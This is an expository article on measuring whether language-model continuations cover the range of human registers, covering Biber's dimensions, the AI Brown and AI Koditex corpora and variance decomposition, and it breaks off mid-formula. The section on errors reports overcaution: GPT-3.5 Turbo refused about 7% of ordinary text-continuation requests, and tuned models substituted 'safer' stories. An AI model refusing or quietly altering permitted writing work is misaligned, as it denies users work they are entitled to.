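# Does language-model text cover the range of human writing? Measuring the diversity of registers in generated output

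## Registers, distributions and the question of coverage

A register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, such as conversation, news reporting or academic prose. Registers differ even in how often they use ordinary words. NLTK's *Accessing Text Corpora and Lexical Resources*, a handbook chapter for a language-processing toolkit, gives word counts for the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million words of English from 1961. *Will* occurs 389 times in the news section and 43 times in the romance fiction, while *could* occurs 86 times in the news and 193 times in the romances. VARIENG's *Basic structure*, a Helsinki description of the corpus, lists 44 texts of press reportage and 29 romances, all of roughly equal length, so *will* occurs on average about nine times per news text and once or twice per romance.

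A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. Its training material contains news, romances, sermons, legal notices and much else. When given long pieces of human writing to continue, a model may reproduce that range of registers or produce a narrower one. One way to measure this is coverage, the share of human texts that have at least one generated text close to them.

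### Register, genre and style

*Register, Genre, and Style*, by the linguists Biber and Conrad, treats the three terms in its title as ways of looking at the same texts. The register view links features found throughout a text to the situation in which it was produced. Conversation is full of *I*, *you* and questions because the speakers are addressing each other, while a news report has few of them because its author addresses nobody in particular. The genre view looks at conventional structures that may appear only once in a text, such as the opening and closing of a letter. The style view looks at choices that reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than the situation, so two novelists can share a register and differ in style.

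People who build corpora use "genre" more loosely, for the conventional category they file a text under, such as press editorial, religion or romance. These labels are convenient because they come with the texts, but they are only a rough guide to register. NLTK's example of a Brown text under "religion" is *Probing the Ethics of Realtors*, which probably reads quite differently from a sermon.

Biber and Conrad make two points that matter for measurement. First, very few registers have a word or construction that no other register uses. Registers differ in how often they use the ones they share, and some words distinguish them far better than others. In a fuller table of the Brown counts from the University of Arizona, for example, *would* appears 244 times in the news and 244 times in the romances. A single passage is therefore weak evidence about a register, and an analyst needs a sample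 of texts. Second, there is no single correct level of generality for defining a register. Academic prose, medical research articles and the methods sections of experimental medical articles are all registers. A model might cover academic prose quite well and still never write a convincing methods section, so any finding about coverage depends on how finely the researchers divided the human texts.

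### A language model as a distribution over continuations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these, in the standard formula that Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, set out:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

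A seed text is the opening part of a human text. When the model is given one, the same product, with the seed added to each condition, gives the probability of every possible continuation. The model therefore defines a distribution over continuations of a given sermon, rather than a single one. The software draws one continuation by picking a token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

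Temperature is a setting that changes how the software draws each token. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. At any other positive temperature τ it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same seed gives the same continuation every time. Some set-ups also discard all but the few most likely tokens before drawing. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) points out that unconventional wording, already unlikely, can then become impossible. It is best to test a model's range at temperature 1 with nothing discarded, because otherwise some of the narrowness may come from the sampling rather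 than the model.

The kind of model being tested also matters. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. G. and Lindsey (2026) explain in *From Simulation to Enaction* that this training pushes the model to spread its probability across continuations when many are plausible. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, usually with human or automated ratings of its answers. The ratings reward answers that people like, which may not be typical of human writing.

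Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave base and tuned models the first 500 words of human texts. The base models continued the texts. The tuned models tended to answer questions in the text, summarize it or rate it, and they needed an extra instruction to continue "in the same manner and style".

Tuned models also give less varied output than their base counterparts, an effect that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) attributes to the composition of the tuning data. But the narrowing is not uniform. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, the median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on web text without chat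 formatting, which is about what six equally likely tokens would give. A seeded continuation falls somewhere in between, since it begins with human text and then accumulates the model's own, which G. and Lindsey found lowers entropy even without chat formatting.

### Why the question concerns collections

A careful reader could check a thousand generated texts one at a time and be unable to tell any of them from human work, even if all thousand were news reports. No single text would reveal this lack of range. According to the web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, this problem persists partly because users notice at once that tuning improves the typical answer, while the loss of diversity is visible only across a whole corpus.

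Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, define human-likeness as a relation between a collection of human texts and a collection of generated texts within a given register. They also compare samples of human text with each other, because two random samples of human news reports will differ a little by chance. This baseline shows how large a difference has to be to be meaningful. Milička and colleagues add that continuations much more uniform than the human texts count as a failed simulation. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some seeds, and the resulting texts had nearly the same scores.

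A collection of generated texts can differ from a human one in its average, its spread, or the parts of the range it leaves empty. Each row below gives invented scores for eight texts on a scale from impersonal (low) to chatty (high). The scale is a simplified version of those that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from grammatical features.

| Collection | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Human texts with a generated text within 1 point |
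|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12, 16, 16, 18, 22, 24, 24, 28 | 20 | 5 | – |
| Generated, shifted | 16, 20, 20, 22, 26, 28, 28, 32 | 24 | 5 | 4 of 8 |
| Generated, narrower | 16, 18, 18, 19, 21, 22, 22, 24 | 20 | 2.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Generated, with gaps | 13, 13, 19, 19, 21, 21, 27, 27 | 20 | 5 | 4 of 8 |

The shifted collection is four points too chatty throughout but as varied as the human one. The narrower collection has the human average but half the spread, with nothing near the human texts at 12 and 28. The collection with gaps matches the human mean and standard deviation exactly but has nothing near the human texts at 16 and 24, which are half of the total. Coverage reflects these gaps, but the shifted collection has the same coverage for a different reason, so coverage is not enough by itself either.

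The loss of a distribution's tails, the rare texts far from the average, is also easy to overlook. In a set of a thousand human texts with a mean score of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, ten texts might score 35. If a model turned those ten into average texts scoring 20, an unusual kind of writing would vanish, but the mean would fall by only 0.15 and the standard deviation would only drop to about 4.8.

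In real output these mismatches tend to occur together. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave tuned models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or just the title of a question from a forum for simple explanations, and compared the results with the originals on readability and four measures of sentence structure. Most of the comparisons showed a shifted mean, a smaller standard deviation and a shorter tail. The depth of sentence structure was a partial exception, since its spread on the forum answers stayed close to the human one. On average, the generated news and Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals, while the forum answers were easier. So a model can keep registers apart, and even exaggerate the differences between them, while reducing the variety within each one.

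### Three targets

"Variety" has at least three meanings in research on generated text, and a result about one says little about the others.

Much of the work concerns repeated answers to a single prompt. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 to each of eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For every request, the tuned model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic made up a larger share of them. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a similar comparison for stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories were substantially less varied in content, and remained so when the researchers asked for several different stories at once.

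Variety across prompts from many registers is separate from variety among answers to one prompt. To measure it, a researcher gives the model a sermon, a news report and a love story, and checks whether the continuations differ from one another as the human texts do. A model at temperature 0 gives the same answer each time to a given prompt, yet it can still continue the sermon as a sermon and the love story as a love story. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference in register between temperatures 0 and 1, which is evidence that this happens in practice.

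A third line of work looks at what a model writes with almost no prompt. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models short neutral openings such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark, without the usual chat formatting, and collected 256,000 texts. More than half of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, was programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Meta's Llama models wrote literary text most often, though that was only 9.1% of their output. These habits are a poor guide to a model's abilities. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's output was legal text, but Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the other models on tests of law.

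Long seed texts mainly test variety across registers. They reveal little about repeated answers unless the researcher draws many continuations per seed, and nothing about unprompted habits, because the seed has already fixed the register. Nieth and colleagues object to the method for this reason, since the model only has to continue the patterns in the seed. They prefer to describe a situation and let the model work out the appropriate language. Their objection is fair, and it weakens a good result, since a model that can continue a sermon might never produce one from a description. But it also makes a bad result more informative, because a model that drifts out of a register after 500 words of example has failed the easier task.

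### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model produces mostly a few kinds of text even though many would be appropriate. Researchers associate it mainly with the training that turns a base language model into an assistant.

Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse, despite the similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as degeneration over generations of models, in which the output of one model pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, the models lose the tails of the original distribution. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Mode collapse can appear in a single model trained on text written by people.

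The literature does not always distinguish model collapse from mode collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 prominent papers on model collapse and found conflicting definitions. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the number of definitions at eight. One of them, the disappearance of whole modes of the real data, is sometimes called mode collapse. The symptoms also overlap, so a thin tail in a model's output is not enough to identify which process caused it. Recent base models are an imperfect comparison too, because they may have been trained on web text written by earlier models. For this reason, Milička and colleagues included davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, which they liken to steel made before the first nuclear tests.

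## Collecting human texts and having a model continue them

To test a model's range of registers, researchers need human texts of many kinds and generated texts that correspond to them. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček published two collections made for this purpose, one in English and one in Czech, in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). The same researchers use these texts in their stylistic benchmark.

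### The design of AI Brown and AI Koditex

The English collection, AI Brown, starts from BE21, a corpus of recent British English that Paul Baker compiled following the design of the Brown Corpus. BE21 contains 500 excerpts of about 2,000 words each. The researchers chose it because it covers many genres and because its texts predate language-model chatbots, so people probably wrote all of them. Its English is also closer to current models' training data than the Brown Corpus's English from 1961 is.

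The Czech collection, AI Koditex, is based on Koditex, a corpus with a similar design. The researchers took 676 written texts from it, with at most one excerpt per source. They left out translations because some might have been done by machine. They also left out poetry, as Milička and colleagues mention in their benchmark paper. The Czech results therefore don't cover poetry or speech.

The researchers then split each text in two. The first 500 words, counting punctuation marks, became the seed text. The rest, about 1,500 words in English and a varying amount in Czech, became the held-out human text, which they did not give to the model. They chose this seed length partly because davinci-002, the oldest model in the set, can process only 2,049 tokens of seed and continuation together, and 500 English words take up about 670 of those tokens.

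Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek continued the seeds. The newest, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, so all of them are now well behind the best models. Base models received only the seed. Tuned models also received an instruction that asked them to continue in the same style, write at least five thousand words, and not worry about whether the facts were correct. No model could have written that much, because the researchers capped the output at 1,400 tokens for older models and 4,096 tokens (about 3,500 English words) for newer ones. The instruction was in English even for the Czech texts, because some models refused to work from a Czech one. Several models still sometimes answered in English or in a mixture of the two languages.

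Most models continued every text in the set twice, once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 1. The English release includes davinci-002 and the base version of Llama 3.1 at temperature 1 only.

The researchers generated another set of texts to imitate ChatGPT as its users knew it in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's leaked system prompt, a long set of standing instructions that precedes a conversation. The prompt did not include a request to continue a text, so they added one. When they put the request before the seed, the model produced about half the intended amount of text and often refused, so they moved it to the end.

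The English collection has about 27 million tokens and the Czech one 21.5 million. Milička and colleagues kept the models' complete responses because companies withdraw old models, and nobody can then repeat the test. They were already too late to include the original GPT-3 from 2020, which they think is probably lost forever.

### How much of the text to show

The researchers used long seeds because they wanted to elicit as wide a range of a model's writing as they could, and 500 words of a sermon carry far more information about its style than a line of instructions. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024), an earlier comparison of human and generated text in six domains, also had models continue texts, but did so because instructions do not suit base models.

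At the other extreme, a researcher can show the model no human text and only describe the situation. Nieth and colleagues prefer this method, which they call implicit register conditioning. For stories, their prompt describes the model as a participant in an online writing forum, gives it a premise that a real user posted, and requests an opening of at least 400 words. For academic writing, the prompt draws on the abstract of a real paper, and for news, on a one-sentence summary of a real article. Each human text yields its own prompt, so the prompts reflect some of the variety of the human collection. Nieth and colleagues call using a long seed explicit register conditioning, and they object that continuing a long seed mainly tests what the model learned in pretraining.

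They also tried something in between, adding up to three human texts from the same register on other subjects. These examples usually helped only a little, but they brought one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, much closer to human stories and news.

An opening sentence gives a model slightly more to work from than a description does. In *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026) gave four models the genre and opening sentence of a work of fiction and had each model write four chapters. They used 1,000 English works from 1800 to 1920 and 1,000 German works from 1780 to 1940. A classifier then sorted every sentence by how it presents the setting. In "action space", characters move through a place and use the things in it. In "perceived space", the place is conveyed as mood or sensation.

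Over whole texts, the human authors used action space more than any other kind of setting, while the models used far too much perceived space. In the first 15 sentences of the English texts, perceived space made up about 19% of the human sentences and 47% of GPT-4.1's. The German results were less uniform, and over whole stories only GPT-4.1 stayed clearly above the human level. Frank Norris's *McTeague*, for example, opens with McTeague eating his Sunday dinner. Norris then sends him to a saloon for beer and on to his office, whereas GPT-4.1 keeps him at the table and describes a grey sky, distant thunder and the smell of old oilcloth.

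However, a single sentence leaves much unspecified, including the date. The human English texts average 25 words per sentence and the models' texts 11 to 17, and some of that gap is probably the difference between Victorian and modern prose. Rohrbacher and colleagues accept that nobody could expect the models to reproduce the style of a period they were not told about. The date seems to matter less for setting, since the human texts show no steady trend in it over the main period of the corpus.

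Long seeds avoid much of this ambiguity because the text shows its date, subject and level of formality. They also work with base models, which Nieth and colleagues had to leave out because these models tend not to follow instructions. Without base models for comparison, nobody can tell how much of a narrow range of registers comes from tuning.

A long seed is also a harder test than the objection suggests. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut stories after 40, 60, 80 or 90% of their sentences and had versions of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, write the rest. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. In the human endings, sentences expressing surprise, curiosity or conflict made up about 41% of *The New Yorker*'s text and 23% of StoryStar's, with the workshop stories in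 between. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three sources was 17.8 percentage points in the human endings but only 3.3 in the fully tuned model's. The flattening appeared at all four cutting points, so a longer seed did not remove it. Li and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on the flattening, because the seed fixes the tone and topic and the model might do worse without it.

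Testing the same tuned model with both descriptions and long seeds would show how much of a failure comes from choosing the wrong register and how much from drifting from the right one.

### What seeds can show about variety

Scores can vary across a set of continuations because the seeds differ and because the model can continue the same seed in different ways. The law of total variance separates these two sources of variation.

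Let X be the score of a continuation on some scale, such as one from impersonal to chatty, and let S be its seed. Write m(S) for the average score of all the continuations that the model might write for that seed, and m for the average over all seeds. The distance of a score from the overall average then has two parts:

X − m = (X − m(S)) + (m(S) − m)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all seeds and continuations gives the two squared parts and a cross term, 2(X − m(S))(m(S) − m). The cross term averages to zero, because for any given seed the continuations that score above m(S) cancel those that score below it. This leaves

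Var(X) = Var(m(S)) + E[Var(X | S)]

or, in words, total variance = variance between seeds + average variance within a seed.

Suppose the seeds come in equal numbers from four registers whose human texts score 5, 15, 25 and 35. The table gives the two terms for three invented models.

| Model | Variance between seeds | Average variance within a seed | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always writes exactly the score of the seed's register | 125 | 0 | 125 |
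| B ignores the seed and picks one of the four scores at random | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| C moves halfway from the overall average towards the seed's register, and varies around that point | 31.25 | 93.75 | 125 |

With one continuation per seed, the total variance is about 125 in all three cases. Model A has the human range of registers because it follows its seeds. Model B has the same total range, but three out of four of its continuations of sermons will not score like sermons. Seeds from many registers therefore add variety only if the model follows them.

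One continuation per seed is enough to detect model B, since the researcher can compare each continuation with the rest of the same human text. Measuring the second term requires several continuations per seed. If single continuations of 40 sermons differ from one another, the cause may be differences between the sermons or randomness in sampling, and the researcher can distinguish these only by having the model continue the same sermon repeatedly.

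AI Brown has one continuation per seed for each model and setting, and one human ending per seed. Comparing the total variances is therefore fair, but AI Brown cannot show whether a model's answers to one seed are as varied as different people's would be. At temperature 0, a model's answers to the same seed should be identical, though Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that the way the hardware groups its calculations can make even these outputs differ.

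Drawing a few continuations per seed helps a researcher measure the variance between seeds, but the result needs a correction. If the researcher averages k continuations for each seed, the variance of those averages is the variance between seeds plus 1/k of the variance within a seed. For example, if the variance is 90 between seeds and 35 within a seed, the researcher gets 125 with one continuation per seed and 97 with five. The five continuations also provide an estimate of the variance within a seed, so the researcher can subtract a fifth of that estimate from 97 to recover the 90.

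*Brittlebench* (2026) applies the same decomposition to right and wrong answers on benchmarks, and notes that it is equivalent to a random-effects analysis of variance, a standard statistical method. *Brittlebench* treats its figure for the prompt's effect as an upper bound when the calculation does not separate out run-to-run variation.

Repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt can account for much of the variance. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each version. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated sampling accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. The rest came from differences between models and from some prompts suiting some models better. Human texts used as prompts, if as different as a sermon and a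 news report, would presumably account for more of the variance than ten versions of one request did, but the split clearly depends on what the researcher measures.

Li and colleagues drew five continuations per seed, so they could measure variety both across seeds and within each one. They used style embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar styles get similar numbers. Across *New Yorker* stories, the base model's variance was about six times the human value, and the fully tuned model's was about half the human value. Within a seed, the variance after the later stages of tuning was around 40% of the base model's. There is no human figure for variance within a seed because stories with several human endings were not available. Tuning reduced both kinds of variety, so comparing one model with many human writers does not fully explain the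 narrower range.

### Texts that several people have continued

Measuring human variance within a seed requires several people to write from the same starting point. The largest source is WritingPrompts, a collection from a Reddit forum where users post premises and others respond with stories. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that it contains 303,358 premise-story pairs, and uses stories written for three popular premises as a human baseline, with one story per author.

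In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) used 759 of the premises, each with 5 to 92 stories. They also used 1,028 short dialogues with five additional human replies each, and sets of sentences that ten people had translated or simplified. For each input, they measured how much the human texts differed from one another and compared this with the differences among a model's outputs. The models, which are now very old, varied less than people did in translation and simplification and somewhat more in stories and dialogue.

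*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), also using premises from the same forum, reports the opposite for recent models. The human stories were consistently less alike than those by any one model. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the measures differ and Giulianelli and colleagues looked at no more than 100 tokens of generated text. But instruction tuning may well explain the reversal, since most recent models have it, while the story generator in the earlier study was a version of GPT-2 that had only learned to continue stories.

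The data are cleaner for single words. *Learning to vary* (2025) gives an example in which 39 people supplied the next word after "There are now rumblings that". Only six gave the most popular answer, *are*, and the listed answers include nearly 20 different words. Such data are useful for checking a model's probabilities, but register is hard to judge from a single word.

How people produce the texts also affects how varied they are. Giulianelli and colleagues warn that one person writing several answers may make them different on purpose, while several people working separately may all write the first thing that comes to mind. Forum users can also read one another's stories. One premise called for entries in a history book and required all the answers to share a world, so the human stories were similar for a reason unavailable to the model.

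None of these collections has several people continuing the same 500 words of a sermon or a legal notice. WritingPrompts comes closest, but it offers only a premise and contains only forum fiction. It can therefore show how much variety to expect among texts written from the same seed, but only for that register. For other registers, somebody would probably have to commission the texts.

### Errors that look like differences in register

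Several things can make generated texts differ from human ones, or resemble them, for reasons that have little to do with a model's range.

Refusals can distort the comparison. With the long ChatGPT prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to continue 7.0% of the English seeds and 7.1% of the Czech ones. With the short instruction at the same temperature, it refused none of the English seeds and 0.9% of the Czech. In a set of 500 texts, a 7% refusal rate would add 35 similar apologies, which would look like a collapse into a single kind of writing. Deleting only the refusals is also a problem, because models probably refuse some subjects and genres more than others, and deletion would hide those gaps. It is safer to remove the matching human texts too and to report the refusals by genre.

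Milička and colleagues deal with this by releasing two versions. In the cleaned version, they delete refusals and prefaces such as "Certainly! Here is a continuation in a similar style:", and drop the text if too little remains. The raw version keeps everything. When a model writes a different and apparently safer story instead of refusing, they leave the story in, since such evasions are part of how the tuned model behaves. Nieth and colleagues start every answer with a stock preface, which should make the model less likely to write its own.

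Long outputs also go wrong in ways that depend on temperature. At temperature 0, some models in AI Brown and AI Koditex got stuck repeating a sentence or a paragraph. A looped text repeats the same grammatical features, which can give it an extreme score on almost any scale. At temperature 1, models tended to drift from the seed's topic, style or even language. In Czech, davinci-002 at this temperature wrote text that the researchers compare to nonsense poetry. Drift can increase a collection's variance without adding any register that people use, so high variance alone is not good evidence of range.

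Rohrbacher and colleagues excluded the models that failed worst, including both versions of Llama 3.1 in Czech. They also dropped several that repeated themselves, broke off or switched language. These exclusions are reasonable, but they limit the published comparisons to models that could do the task at all.

Unequal text length is perhaps the easiest problem to overlook. The totals for AI Brown imply averages of about 630 words per text for GPT-4 at temperature 1 and about 2,700 for Gemini 2.0 Flash at temperature 0, compared with roughly 1,500 for the held-out human text. The rate of a grammatical feature varies more by chance in short texts than in long ones, so a model that writes short texts can seem more varied than it is.

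In the OLMo experiment, the base model's continuations of *The New Yorker* texts averaged 12 sentences, while the human endings averaged 56. If sentences varied independently, averaging over 12 instead of 56 would more than quadruple the variance, so part of the base model's sixfold variance may be due to length. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fixed number of sentences, the variance still fell with tuning.

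Nieth and colleagues cut every text, human or generated, at the first sentence end after 400 tokens, with a limit of 440. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) also repeats its measurements on opening stretches of fixed length. Both texts should also start at the same point, because the end of an article often reads differently from its beginning. A continuation that begins at word 501 should be compared with the human text from word 501 onwards. Generating a text one chapter at a time can cause a similar problem. Rohrbacher and colleagues found that perceived space rose at the start of each chapter, since the models treated each new request as a new opening. The effect was too small to explain their main result.

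Excerpts by the same author resemble one another, so including several of them also reduces the apparent variety of the human collection and makes it effectively a smaller sample. Taking one excerpt per source, as in AI Koditex, prevents the most serious cases but still allows two books by the same person. In the OLMo experiment, 28 people wrote the 230 workshop stories, an average of about eight each.

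The seeds may also have been in a model's training data. If the model reproduces the original text, the continuation is human writing, which hides any difference between the model's own writing and human writing. Milička and colleagues could not rule out that BE21 was in the training data, but they found no continuation that reproduced the original. Rohrbacher and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words and found only the opening sentence of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Gemma 3 had reproduced. These checks detect copying, but a model trained on a novel may also write more like its author without repeating any sentences.

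Finally, texts collected as human writing may come from a chatbot. Nieth and colleagues used only data from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Li and colleagues collected their StoryStar stories in February 2026 from a site that does not review submissions, so some may be partly or wholly AI-written. That would make StoryStar look closer to the model than it should, and in their results it is much closer than *The New Yorker*. But the workshop stories are about as close, and those went through drafts and feedback under supervision, so contamination is unlikely to be the main reason.

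### The human-against-human baseline

Small samples of human text differ more by chance than large ones. If human scores have a standard deviation of 5, the difference between the averages of two independent samples of n texts has a standard error of 5 × √(2/n). This is about 0.3 for samples of 500 texts, the size of the whole Brown Corpus, and about 1.3 for samples of 29, the number of romances in it. A shift of one point would therefore be strong evidence of a difference across the whole corpus, but could easily arise by chance among the romances. Comparing each continuation with the rest of the human text it was generated from reduces this noise, since the two usually share a register, but does not remove it.

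A formula can give the baseline for simple averages, but researchers can find it by experiment for more complicated measures of distance. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples from the human texts of a register, measured the distance between them, and used the range of results as the distance to expect by chance. With news articles, the distance fell steeply as the samples grew from 50 to 400 texts and slowly after that. They settled on 600 texts per sample, and every model they tested was farther from the human texts than the baseline range. The baseline is comparable with a model's distance only if both are measured with the same number of texts, text length and features.

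Milička and colleagues use a different baseline, the difference between the first 500 words of each human text and the rest. This detects shifts within a text that random samples would miss. On the first of Biber's scales, which runs from informational to involved (roughly, from impersonal to chatty), the later parts of the English texts scored 1.5 points lower on average than the openings, meaning they were more informational. A model that reproduced this shift would seem to be drifting if its continuations were compared only with their seeds. In the Czech corpus none of these shifts was statistically significant, so a baseline from one corpus cannot be used for another.

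A third baseline compares two groups of people who started from the same text. For each premise in WritingPrompts, Giulianelli and colleagues split the human stories into two groups and measured how much the variation differed between them. GPT-2's distances from the human stories overlapped with the distances between the two groups, but were somewhat larger on average. They could not do this for the dialogues, because five replies are too few to divide. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison for single words and finds that GPT-2 does worst where people disagree most.

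This third baseline most closely matches what a model does with a seed, because the model continues a text that somebody else began. The two parts of a BE21 text share an author, so their styles are likely to be closer than if a stranger had written the second part. A model that does somewhat worse than the BE21 baseline may still do as well as a human stranger would.

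## Scoring register and measuring the average shift

To compare a model's continuations with the matching human texts, researchers need to score the register of each text. The most established method is multidimensional analysis, which Biber published in 1988 to compare kinds of speech and writing. It scores every text on several scales, such as the one from informational to involved. Milička and colleagues use these scores in their benchmark to measure how far a model's continuations shift, on average, from the human texts.

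### Finding features that occur together

Biber's method starts from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. Lancaster University's *Multidimensional analysis instructions*, a guide to an online tool for such analyses, lists them all. Many are familiar classes, such as nouns, past-tense verbs, passives and first-person pronouns. Others are more specific, such as contractions, split infinitives and hedges like *maybe*. Average word length and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, describe the vocabulary as a whole.

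A program counts the features in each text, usually per thousand words or some other fixed amount. These counts can't be compared directly across features, because even a text with unusually few nouns has far more nouns than split infinitives. The analyst therefore standardises each count by subtracting the feature's average over all the texts and dividing by its standard deviation. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores*, this gives every feature equal weight. A standardised count of +1 means the text is one standard deviation above the average for that feature.

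Factor analysis then finds features that tend to be frequent in the same texts. It models the correlations between all 2,211 pairs of features using a few underlying variables, called factors. Each feature has a loading on each factor, normally between −1 and 1, that measures how closely the feature follows the factor. For one of Biber's factors, the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English* gives loadings of 0.90 for past-tense verbs and 0.73 for third-person pronouns. If that factor were the only connection between the two features, their correlation would be the product of the loadings, about 0.66, so texts with many past-tense verbs would usually have plenty of *he*, *she* and *they* too.

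The calculation groups the features but doesn't name the groups, so Biber had to work out what the features in each one had in common. One factor includes past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, which are both useful for telling stories, so it became the narrative dimension. On another factor, verbs of thinking such as *believe* have a loading of 0.96, and leaving out *that*, as in "I think he left", has a loading of 0.91. Nouns and long words have negative loadings on the same factor, so they tend to be scarce where the other features are frequent. Biber interpreted this as a contrast between involved and informational language.

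The number of factors is also partly a matter of judgement. A table of Biber's results in teaching material from Lancaster University has a seventh factor, consisting only of *seem* and *appear*, that is not in the standard set of dimensions.

The table below gives the six English dimensions with the ends labelled as in the benchmark, along with a few typical features.

| Dimension | Positive end | Negative end | Typical features |
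|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Positive: verbs of thinking, contractions, *I* and *you*. Negative: nouns, long words |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Positive: past tense, *he*, *she* and *they* |
| 3 | Situation-dependent reference | Explicit reference | Positive: adverbs of time and place. Negative: relative clauses with *who* or *which* |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | Positive: *must*, *should*, *will*, clauses with *if* |
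| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Positive: passives, linking words such as *therefore* |
| 6 | Elaborated in real time | Integrated | Positive: *that* clauses after verbs, *this* and *those* |

According to the University of Bamberg, the first dimension reflects a text's purpose and whether its author produced it in real time or could edit it. These usually go together in human language, because people who are chatting have little time to pack information into noun phrases. A language model produces a chatty letter and a legal notice by the same process, so it can only imitate the features of hurried human speech and writing.

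The third dimension runs from explicit reference, which identifies people and things within the text ("the tenant who signed the lease"), to situation-dependent reference, which relies on the reader knowing the setting ("she was here yesterday"). The choice of positive end is a convention. Biber's 1988 analysis gave positive scores to explicit reference, whereas Milička and colleagues list it as the negative end. Anyone who scores new texts should therefore check the sign on a clear case such as a legal notice, which ought to score as explicit.

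### Working out a dimension score

To get a text's score on a dimension, the analyst adds the standardised counts of the features with positive loadings and subtracts those of the features with negative loadings. The example below applies this rule to three features of Dimension 1. All the numbers are invented, and the counts are per thousand words.

| Feature | Average count | Standard deviation | Love story: count | Love story: standardised | Legal notice: count | Legal notice: standardised |
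|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs of thinking | 20 | 10 | 35 | +1.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Contractions | 15 | 20 | 25 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Nouns | 180 | 40 | 140 | −1.0 | 260 | +2.0 |

The love story scores 1.5 + 0.5 − (−1.0) = 3.0, and the legal notice scores −1.5 − 0.75 − 2.0 = −4.25. The love story gains a point for having few nouns. Real scores on this dimension span a much wider range because they combine more than twenty features.

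Loadings determine which features belong to a dimension, but the sum does not weight features by their loadings. The online tool from Lancaster University includes any feature whose loading is above 0.35 or below −0.35. A feature that barely passes this threshold counts as much as one with a loading of 0.96.

Texts with different grammar can also have the same score. If the love story had only an average number of verbs of thinking but 55 contractions, it would still score 3.0. A model could therefore match a human text's score on a dimension while using a different mix of features.

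For the English texts, Milička and colleagues used the Multidimensional Analysis Tagger, a free program by the linguist Andrea Nini. The program labels the grammar of a text automatically and, as Nini describes, plots the text on Biber's 1988 dimensions. Because these dimensions are fixed in advance, adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the others. But they capture the main ways in which Biber's human texts differed, so a model habit that never distinguished human registers may not affect any of the six scores.

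Czech needs scales of its own because its grammar is so different. Cvrček and other linguists had already derived eight dimensions from 137 features of the texts in Koditex. The dimensions contrast:

- dynamic with static texts
- spontaneous with prepared texts
- high with low cohesion
- many themes with a single theme
- frequent with infrequent signs of addressing somebody
- general with particular statements
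- looking ahead with looking back
- attitudes with facts

The Czech scales come from the same corpus as the seeds, while the English ones come from much older texts than those in BE21. A point on a Czech scale therefore has no direct equivalent on an English one.

### How the benchmark combines the scores

For each text, the benchmark uses the scores of the first 500 words, the held-out human text and the generated continuation. Call these h₁, h₂ and g. On each dimension there are two differences to calculate:

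Δ = h₂ − g  (held-out human text minus generated text)

i = h₂ − h₁  (second human part minus first human part)

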